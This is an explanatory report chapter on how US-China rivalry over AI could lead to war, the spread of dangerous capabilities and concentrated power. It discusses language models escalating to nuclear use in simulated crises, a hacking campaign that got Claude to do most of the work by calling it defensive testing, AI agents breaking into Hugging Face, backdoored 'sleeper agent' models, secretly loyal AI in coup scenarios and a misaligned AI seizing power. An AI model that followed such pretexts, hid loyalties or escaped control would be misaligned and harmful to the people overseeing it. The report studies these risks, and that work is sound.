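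The Soviet Union later built a partly automatic system, known in the West as the "dead hand", to help order a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues consider it a precedent for giving AI a role in launch decisions, and think automation would appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but other nuclear states may not follow that rule.

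Keeping a person in charge also helps less if that person has no time to question the machine. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew members, after the system misclassified the aircraft as an enemy missile. The soldiers had formal control over the decision to fire, but they had about a minute to decide and little information with which to reject the system's classification.

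AI could also make leaders more careful. It doesn't get tired or angry, and it might detect that a warning conflicts with other evidence. But Rendall and colleagues point out that systems trained on human data may reproduce human biases, and that an enemy can manipulate their inputs. They also cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who suggests that an AI built to assume purely rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that people avoided.

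### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4, in simulations of eight fictional countries. In each simulation, copies of one model ran all eight countries. Over 14 turns, each country could choose from 27 actions that ranged from sending messages to launching nuclear weapons. The simulations began with a calm world, an invasion or a cyberattack.

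All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to build up weapons against each other. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All these models are now obsolete, so the experiment matters mainly because it was the first systematic one of its kind.

Payne (2026) tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose one, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

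At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% escalated to threats of strategic nuclear attack. Models sometimes reduced the violence, but none ever surrendered or made a major concession. Attacks on the opponent's whole country were rare. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game without a time limit, but it became much more aggressive under a deadline and won 75% of those games.

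These results don't show that a model would start a nuclear war if a government consulted it. The games had winners, which may have led the models to treat them as contests, and nobody could die. The models may also have drawn on the many novels and strategy games in which nuclear crises end badly. With only 21 games, the percentages for individual models are based on very few cases. The change in GPT-5.2 is still worrying, because an official who had tested it only in crises without time pressure would have thought it cautious.

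In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models that simulated teams of players. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions. Telling a model that all its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made little difference to its choices. This suggests the models were poor at imitating how different people behave under pressure, which is a problem for Kreps's plan to use AI to predict a rival's reactions.

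### Taiwan's chip industry

The United States and China might fight over Taiwan, which is also important to their rivalry over AI because TSMC, the chipmaker based there, makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors, including Nvidia's AI chips. China's claim to the island is much older than the chip industry and would remain if the factories moved elsewhere.

A war would probably stop production even if no bomb hit a factory, since TSMC needs foreign chemicals, imported fuel and engineers from ASML. Some Taiwanese politicians call the island's chip industry a "silicon shield". On this view, China holds back because its own manufacturers need Taiwanese chips, and the United States has a strong economic reason to defend Taiwan.

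Export controls weaken the protection that Taiwan's chip industry gives it against a Chinese attack. American rules already keep most of TSMC's best AI chips from Chinese customers, so China has less to lose if TSMC's factories stop. American companies would lose their main source of new chips, and their lead in compute would stop growing. A Chinese government that feared falling permanently behind could therefore slow American AI by blockading Taiwan, without attacking the United States.

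This remains a poor reason to start a war. American data centres would keep running on the chips they already have, while China would face sanctions, the loss of other Taiwanese chips and possibly a war with the United States. An invading army would be unlikely to capture working factories. The fear of falling behind in AI is more likely to persuade a government to act on an existing wish to take Taiwan than to create that wish.

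A war over Taiwan could also spread to AI data centres. Mueller notes that, whatever started the fighting, either power might attack the other's data centres to weaken its economy or force it to back down. AI could change China's chances of success. Fearon thinks better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack, but he expects AI to favour defenders overall, because attackers have to move in the open.

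Fearon compares conventional wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. In a nuclear crisis, the side that cares more about the outcome can prevail over a stronger opponent. Because the United States depends on TSMC, it has more reason to accept risk to defend Taiwan. TSMC plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona. As its factories there grow, American companies will lose less if China seizes Taiwan, but Beijing may also conclude that Washington would risk less to defend the island.

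## Misuse: how rivalry could spread dangerous capabilities

Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause serious harm. A state might use it to shut down an enemy's power grid, a criminal gang to extort money from hospitals, or a terrorist group to start an epidemic. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. No person told AI agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, so that incident was a failure of control, not misuse.

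People would misuse AI even if the United States and China were close allies, because gangs would still want money and companies would still publish models to win customers. The question is how much rivalry adds to this misuse. Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report*, written for charitable donors, treats the spread of dangerous technology as one of three routes from rivalry to catastrophe, alongside war and accidents. It also warns that the size and sometimes even the direction of these effects are uncertain.

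Rivalry could spread dangerous capabilities in four ways:

- Governments build offensive tools, which then leak.
- Companies give models away to win markets, and governments encourage them in order to gain influence.
- Spies and competitors steal or copy models.
- Governments that distrust each other stop working together against criminals and terrorists.

### The hacking tools that leaked from the NSA

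The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, built a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows and reportedly used it for five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw (IBTimes UK, *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*). From the summer of 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers published stolen NSA tools online. After learning of the theft, the NSA warned Microsoft about a month before this tool was published (Fortune, 2017), and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017.

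Many computer owners did not install the security update. On 12 May, a program called WannaCry began locking computers and demanding payment. It disabled hundreds of thousands of machines in more than 150 countries, some of them in hospitals, according to the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017), which blamed North Korea. NotPetya followed on 27 June, spreading from Ukraine around the world and leaving one Pennsylvania hospital group without its most important computer systems for about a week. The U.S. Department of Justice has accused Russian military intelligence officers of the attack (*Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, 2020), though no court has tried them. CyberScoop cites estimates of up to $10 billion for the worldwide cost.

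Rivalry explains only part of this, because an intelligence agency would want such tools against terrorists even if its country had no powerful rival. But rivalry probably had a larger role in the leak. *Leaked NSA Hacking Tools* (Schneier, 2019) notes that most people believe the Shadow Brokers were a front for the Russian government. If so, one great power published another's hacking tools to embarrass it, and North Korea then obtained them.

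A group linked to China was using one of the NSA's tools in March 2016, months before the agency's tools first leaked, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team of the EU institutions, says nobody knows how the group got the tool. The security company Symantec, which discovered this, thought the group might have reconstructed it after seeing it used in an attack. A state that uses a cyberweapon may therefore enable its target to copy it.

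Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) compared the theft to the US military losing some of its Tomahawk missiles, and called on governments to report software flaws instead of hoarding them. Security experts quoted by Fortune put more of the blame on the Shadow Brokers and on users who had not installed the patch. Rivalry makes Microsoft's proposal harder to adopt, because a government that reports every flaw it finds gives up a way of collecting intelligence that its rivals may keep using.

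### The Soviet germ weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the Soviet Union decided to massively expand its own programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty banning such weapons. The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, some of which could have begun making thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of being ordered to. The British draft of the treaty had provided for on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them.

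According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), several of the motives for the Soviet programme came directly from rivalry. Soviet officials did not believe that the Americans had really ended their own programme, and the KGB told Soviet scientists that the American work continued in secret. The generals wanted to match every new Western technology, and the West was far ahead in genetics. They were also planning for a possible war with China, whose troops had fought Soviet forces on the border in 1969.

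Soviet scientists had their own reasons for supporting weapons research. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the leadership, wanted money for modern biology and understood that the state would pay for weapons sooner than for medicines. Zilinskas calls this playing "the military card". American AI companies have similarly cited competition with China when asking the US government for money or lighter regulation.

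The United States may have made matters worse by using a double agent to send Moscow false messages that a secret germ weapons programme was continuing after 1969. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in a 2012 book that this disinformation may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to break the treaty. The two claims are compatible, since the messages could have influenced which weapons the Soviet Union made without causing its germ weapons programme.

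The case is strong evidence that fear of a rival can lead a state to build weapons it has promised to give up, but much weaker evidence that such weapons then spread. Leitenberg finds that there was virtually no proliferation, although NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* reports continuing concern about Russia's scattered collections of pathogens and about former weapons scientists finding work abroad. The programme's worst known disaster was an accident in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

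After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and the EU paid to convert many of the laboratories to civilian work, and this cooperation between former enemies probably helped to contain the danger. It also helped that a thief had to remove live cultures from a guarded building and know how to handle them, whereas the NSA's tools were files that anyone could copy. AI models are also files, so the NSA leak is the better guide to how they might spread.

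### How far AI already helps hackers

Documented misuse of AI by states has so far been mainly spying. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had used ChatGPT, mostly for routine work such as translation and correcting code. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a more serious case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude model against about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a few of them. Anthropic said the hackers had presented the work to Claude as defensive testing, and that Claude had carried out 80–90% of it itself.

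Claude also invented some of its findings, which slowed the hackers down. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little evidence for them to check its claims. If the claims are true, keeping a model's weights private does not prevent misuse, but it did allow Anthropic to notice the campaign and close the accounts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it on their own computers.

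The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how soon similar abilities appear in open-weight models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI gave open and closed models the same 70 hacking tasks, then counted the months between each open model's release and that of a closed model with a similar score. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind the closed models.

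The testers also ran longer exercises in simulated company networks. One had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

These figures have important limits. The simulated networks had no defenders, so success in them does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected bank. The testers made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so those models may be slightly better than they appeared. Two closed models also made unusually large advances in April 2026 that open models had yet to match. Kimi K3, the next leading open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but did not match the two closed models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

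Open models are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A low price matters most to criminals, who can profit from attacking thousands of small targets even if most attempts fail.

The lag gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers have equally good models that nobody can monitor. But defenders may not use that time. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited, and NotPetya struck 105 days after. NotPetya had other ways to spread, but both attacks suggest that four months is a short time for hospitals and small companies with old equipment to fix their systems.

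### A laboratory trial of AI and biology

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that AI models beat PhD-level experts by up to 60% on some open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. But building a weapon takes practical skill as well as knowledge. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995, had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks all failed.

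Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could supply that practical skill. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks on harmless tasks that stood in for the steps needed to make a virus.

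Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, and those who had AI thought it was less useful by the end than they had at the start.

AI could still help novices, despite the trial's main result. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI got further through the work at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

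Participants also received the equipment and materials, which a terrorist would have to obtain. But the models are now more than a year old, and a trained biologist might get much more out of them than a beginner. The evidence makes a sudden wave of germ weapons made by amateurs look unlikely with the AI of 2025, but we can infer little from it about the AI of 2026 or about states, which can hire experts.

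### Open weights as a means of competition

A company that is behind has a good reason to give its models away, because developers around the world may then build on them instead of on the leader's. This is one reason most leading Chinese companies publish their best models. Rivalry has also pushed American companies to publish models. Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about publishing its models. In its AI plan that July, the Trump administration said that open models have "geostrategic value". In August, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019, and Altman welcomed the prospect of the world building on American AI "based on democratic values".

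When a government encourages the open release of AI models, a rival's military can use them too. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military intelligence tool on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no way to enforce it. Within days Meta gave American defence agencies permission to use Llama.

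The main argument against open release is that nobody can reverse it. A developer can improve the safeguards on a closed model, ban a user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, others can remove the safeguards and keep copies indefinitely. Even the original safeguards may be weak. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 helped with hacking tasks without refusing. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused but complied when AISI's testers asked again.

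Defenders of open models point to benefits that AISI also recognises. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and no supplier can change or withdraw it. Independent researchers can examine the weights, as some kinds of safety research require. Open models also make users less dependent on a few companies.

They add that critics should count only the marginal risk, meaning the harm a new model makes possible beyond what people could already do with search engines, closed models and older open ones. In July 2024 a US Commerce Department agency adopted this test and found too little evidence to justify restrictions. The test is sensible for a single release, but if each country's developers measure their next release against their rival's last one, every step can look small while the total danger grows. OpenAI made a similar comparison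 before publishing its open models in 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible and found that it added little to what existing open models, many of them Chinese, could do.

The balance probably differs between fields, since defenders can repair software faster than they can contain an epidemic. Publishing a model that gave substantial help with biological weapons would therefore be much harder to justify. The laboratory trial suggests that models did not yet give that much help by mid-2025. Developers can also leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data. This is harder to undo than training the model to refuse, though a skilled user could restore some of the knowledge.

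### Stealing models and guarding them

Rivalry gives a state a reason to steal models that its competitor will not publish. The developer cannot monitor how a stolen model is used, and the thief may then lose it to somebody else, as may have happened with the NSA's hacking tools. Microsoft's patch eventually made the NSA's Windows tool much less useful, but no single patch would do that to a stolen model that can look for new flaws.

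Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is slower and less complete than theft. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse at hacking than the best American models. A distilled model learns mainly what is in the answers it was trained on, and American companies try to block answers that would help hackers. If that explanation is correct, safeguards on closed models also limit what distilled copies can do.

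But the same rivalry makes governments and companies guard their best models more closely, much as the United States guarded its atomic secrets after 1946. Rivalry therefore favours open release when the contest is over markets and secrecy when it is over military power. Partly for this reason, a more intense contest between Washington and Beijing might spread fewer models, although it would also encourage theft and secret weapons programmes.

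### Policing other people's weapons

Police and intelligence agencies need help from other countries to catch criminals who work across borders, and rivalry can suddenly end that help. In August 2022 China suspended talks with the United States on drugs and cross-border crime because Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan. They resumed work on drugs only after their presidents met in November 2023. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a ransomware gang, at the United States' request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and Russian officials later said the Americans had closed the channel for such cases.

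Rivals have also worked together to keep dangerous weapons from other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted what looked like preparations for a South African nuclear test. Moscow told Washington, and pressure from both governments and their allies helped to stop the test. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, though the treaty is only one reason the number is that low.

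The cooperation lapsed when a superpower needed an ally. In the 1980s the United States tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme because Pakistan was helping it fight the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in that programme, later sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Washington and Beijing have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, but Beijing would see a ban on publishing powerful models much as it saw the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union, which drafted the treaty, already had large arsenals and were asking others to do without. China, which had tested its first bomb only four years earlier, denounced the treaty as a superpower monopoly and did not join until 1992. A ban on publishing models would deprive Chinese companies of one of their best ways of competing, while the leading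 American companies already keep their weights private.

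## Concentrated power and the loss of human autonomy

Rivalry over AI could take away people's autonomy even if it never caused a catastrophe. Individuals, peoples, smaller states and humanity as a whole can each lose control of their affairs while the others keep it.

| Who loses | What is lost | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The ability to form aims and act on them free of coercion and manipulation | An activist whom the police of a democracy watch constantly |
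| A people | The ability to criticise, choose and remove its rulers | Chile after the military coup of 1973 |
| A smaller state | The ability to set policy without a stronger state's permission | Finland in the Cold War, which stayed democratic but deferred to Moscow in foreign policy |
| Humanity | The ability to steer its common course and correct its mistakes | None so far |

People can be well off and still lack autonomy. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. By the same reasoning, a country would lack autonomy if an ally could cut off its access to AI, even if the ally never did. So would a population governed well by machines it could not remove from power.

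### Surveillance and the individual

The argument that rivalry erodes individual autonomy starts with a government that fears a powerful rival and so looks for spies and subversives at home. AI lets it watch everyone instead of a few suspects, because software can search camera footage, messages and payments that no police force has enough staff to examine. Fear of the rival also makes courts and voters more willing to allow this surveillance. People who think the state is watching them then avoid doing things they have every right to do.

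Some evidence supports the last step. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that people read fewer Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. The weakest premise is that governments watch their citizens because of rivalry, since they also do it to prevent crime, terrorism and protest.

The most detailed evidence on AI surveillance comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from an automated database of news reports. They then searched almost three million Chinese government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with makers of facial-recognition AI. Their basic equation, for prefecture *i* in quarter *t*, is:

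AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = β · Unrestᵢ,ₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢ,ₜ

The left side is the amount of facial-recognition AI that local security bodies bought in the next quarter. The term α controls for whatever affected all of China in a given quarter, γ controls for lasting differences between prefectures, X covers local conditions such as economic output, and ε is the unexplained part. β was about 0.20, so a rise of one standard deviation in unrest was associated with a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases a quarter later.

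Something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used local weather, which affects whether people protest but should not otherwise affect what the police buy. They combined 18 weather measures with information on whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38.

The technology also seems to reduce unrest. Weather that normally encourages unrest had less effect in prefectures whose police had already bought more facial-recognition AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have this effect. Police forces that bought more of this AI then hired fewer people and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

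The companies benefited as well. Two years after its first contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products (48.6%) than it otherwise would have. Some of these were for ordinary commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, but they do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression.

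In a companion study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists counted 201 facial-recognition export deals by Chinese companies and 128 by American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial-recognition AI from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. They were not especially likely to buy it from the United States, or to buy other advanced technology from China.

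Neither study measures rivalry between states. In both, the buyers were responding to unrest among their own citizens, which suggests that they would have wanted the technology even without a foreign rival. A study could show that rivalry matters by finding, for example, that Chinese police bought more AI when relations with Washington worsened. The United States has also used the technology war against surveillance. In October 2019 its Commerce Department put several Chinese facial-recognition companies on the Entity List for their part in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

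### Secrecy, emergencies and the laboratories

A people can govern itself only if it can find out what its rulers are doing. Katzke and Futerman fear that the winners of a race to superintelligence could seize power at home. They add that a racing state would have to build superintelligence quickly, in secret and without consulting the public.

Even senior elected officials were told little about the Manhattan Project. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, agreed not to look into it. He received his first full briefing on the bomb in April 1945, nearly two weeks after he became president. Such secrecy can be justified in wartime, but it means voters and most of their representatives have no say until the decisions have been made.

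Emergencies also weaken the courts. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, deferring to the army's claims about national security. But in 1952, when Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to keep them running through a strike, the court ruled that he had no power to do so.

Close ties between governments and AI companies could remove another check. A company that needs the government's goodwill to win contracts, build power plants and get export licences has less reason to expose official abuses. Officials who depend on the company for weapons and intelligence have less reason to regulate it. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives from Meta, OpenAI, Palantir and a start-up as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it.

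The most doubtful premise is that rivalry will lead the state to concentrate control of frontier AI. The United States has not nationalised its AI laboratories, and several companies still compete openly for customers. But if officials came to believe that AGI was close and would be decisive, they would have stronger reasons to centralise the work and keep it secret.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group, or even one person, could seize power using AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the most likely plotters, and argues that established democracies would be at risk too.

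The argument starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. An elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson and colleagues see three ways in which AI could remove that kind of protection:

- Singular loyalty: machines replace soldiers and officials and obey one leader, so nobody remains to refuse an illegal order.
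- Secret loyalty: someone with access to a model trains it to serve them while it appears to serve everybody else.
- Exclusive access: a few people have AI that is far better at planning or hacking than anything their opponents can use.

A plot is easier to keep secret when it needs fewer accomplices. Suppose it needs 500 people, each with an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to about 90%. Real people influence one another, so the exact figures mean little, but the difference is very large.

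Secret loyalty is technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. But these models responded to a simple trigger, and a coup would require a model to pursue somebody's interests over a long period without being caught.

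Rivalry gives armed forces a reason to automate before anyone has settled which orders a machine should refuse. It also gives governments a reason to keep the best models secret, which makes it harder to discover whether a model is secretly loyal to a particular person or group. In 2026, the weakest part of the argument that AI could help a small group seize power is the assumption that the group would have exclusive access to capable AI. Several American companies have models of similar strength, and good open-weight models follow within months, so the group's opponents would have capable AI too. That would change if one project began to improve its AI much faster than the others.

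One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that such a coup would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over two of these dangers, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, reached the courts. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts, most of which neither side contests.

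American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told the company to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

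On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it did not, he said, he would either declare the company a risk to the department's supply chain or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The two threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

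Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a possible contract and told him "we are very close here".

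The department had relied on two laws, and two courts reached different results. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in that case, passed to protect military systems, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. Judge Rita Lin found no sign that Anthropic would do this. Once Anthropic delivers a model, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what the department asks it. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

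On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse necessary work. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the definition of a risk depended on what Anthropic did, not why. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

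The majority relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation. Lin had considered what appear to be the same two episodes and gave them little weight. In the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In the second, an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked about an operation, but Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection.

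The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but other agencies may use it. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

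Both sides can appeal to self-government. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that officials answerable to the president and the public should decide how to wage war, and that a supplier should not be able to withhold critical technology. The point is serious because nobody elected Amodei. But self-government also depends on the public's freedom to criticise the government, and Lin found that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic.

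Anthropic's restrictions were a weak protection because they existed only in a contract that the company had no technical means to enforce. The department also had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. A law limiting surveillance and autonomous weapons would bind every supplier and come from elected representatives.

The appeals court's reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants AI to resist a coup. Katzke and Futerman compare a safe military AI to a soldier who refuses illegal orders. Such a model might sometimes refuse a legal order by mistake, and the ruling lets the department treat those refusals as a security risk. In October, 17 former national security officials warned the court that companies would hesitate to build in safeguards the department might dislike, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials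 Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Rivalry with China played at most an indirect role. The reasons the California court quotes from the government's four-page justification concern Anthropic's conduct, while the former officials cited China as a reason to keep Claude. War had a clearer effect. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the dangers of interfering during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

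### Smaller states between two suppliers

Smaller states could lose independence because they run their hospitals, armies and tax offices on AI they cannot make. Oxford University research reported by the New York Times in June 2025 found that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the specialised data centres that other organisations could use. A government that relies on these companies may have to consider what Washington or Beijing would think of its policies.

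The International Criminal Court in The Hague has already experienced this on a small scale. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the court's chief prosecutor had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never cut off services to the court itself, but the court decided later that year to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

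Rivalry can force states to choose a side. The Emirati company G42 once worked with Huawei and held shares in Chinese technology companies. Under American pressure, it agreed to remove its Chinese equipment and sell those shares, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The Emirates gained access to American technology and gave up some freedom to deal with China.

Several governments are trying to become more self-reliant:

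- Switzerland's public universities published Apertus, an open model with its training data, in September 2025. It was roughly as good as leading open models from the previous year.
- India set aside about $1.25 billion for AI in 2024, much of it for processors that local companies and researchers can rent cheaply.
- South Korea chose five teams in 2025 to build national models from scratch. In January 2026 it dropped one of the favourites, Naver, which had used a component of Alibaba's Qwen model.

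All these projects still depend mainly on Nvidia's chips. A country with its own model can keep basic services running if a foreign supplier withdraws, and can make sure the model handles its languages well. But it remains dependent on the United States, and a weaker domestic model may put its companies and armed forces at a disadvantage.

The argument's weakest premise is that rivalry makes smaller states dependent. They would depend on foreign AI even if the two powers were friends, and they might then have only one seller. In the 1950s India obtained steelworks from the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain, partly because each side in the Cold War wanted its goodwill. Chinese open-weight models give smaller states a similar choice of supplier today, although a government that uses one also gets the developer's censorship of subjects such as Taiwan.

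But competition for influence has also led great powers to use force against smaller states. The United States helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956. Having a choice of suppliers protects a smaller state only as long as both rivals prefer winning it over to coercing it.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that small improvements in AI could gradually remove people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. Humanity might lose control of its course this way without a coup, a war, a hostile AI or any single breakthrough.

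They reason that these systems have served people reasonably well partly because the systems depended on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can strike, refuse to buy, emigrate or rebel. If AI does most of the work, those threats lose their force. Governments might still hold elections, but AI systems could write the laws, shape the debate about them and produce the wealth that pays for the state.

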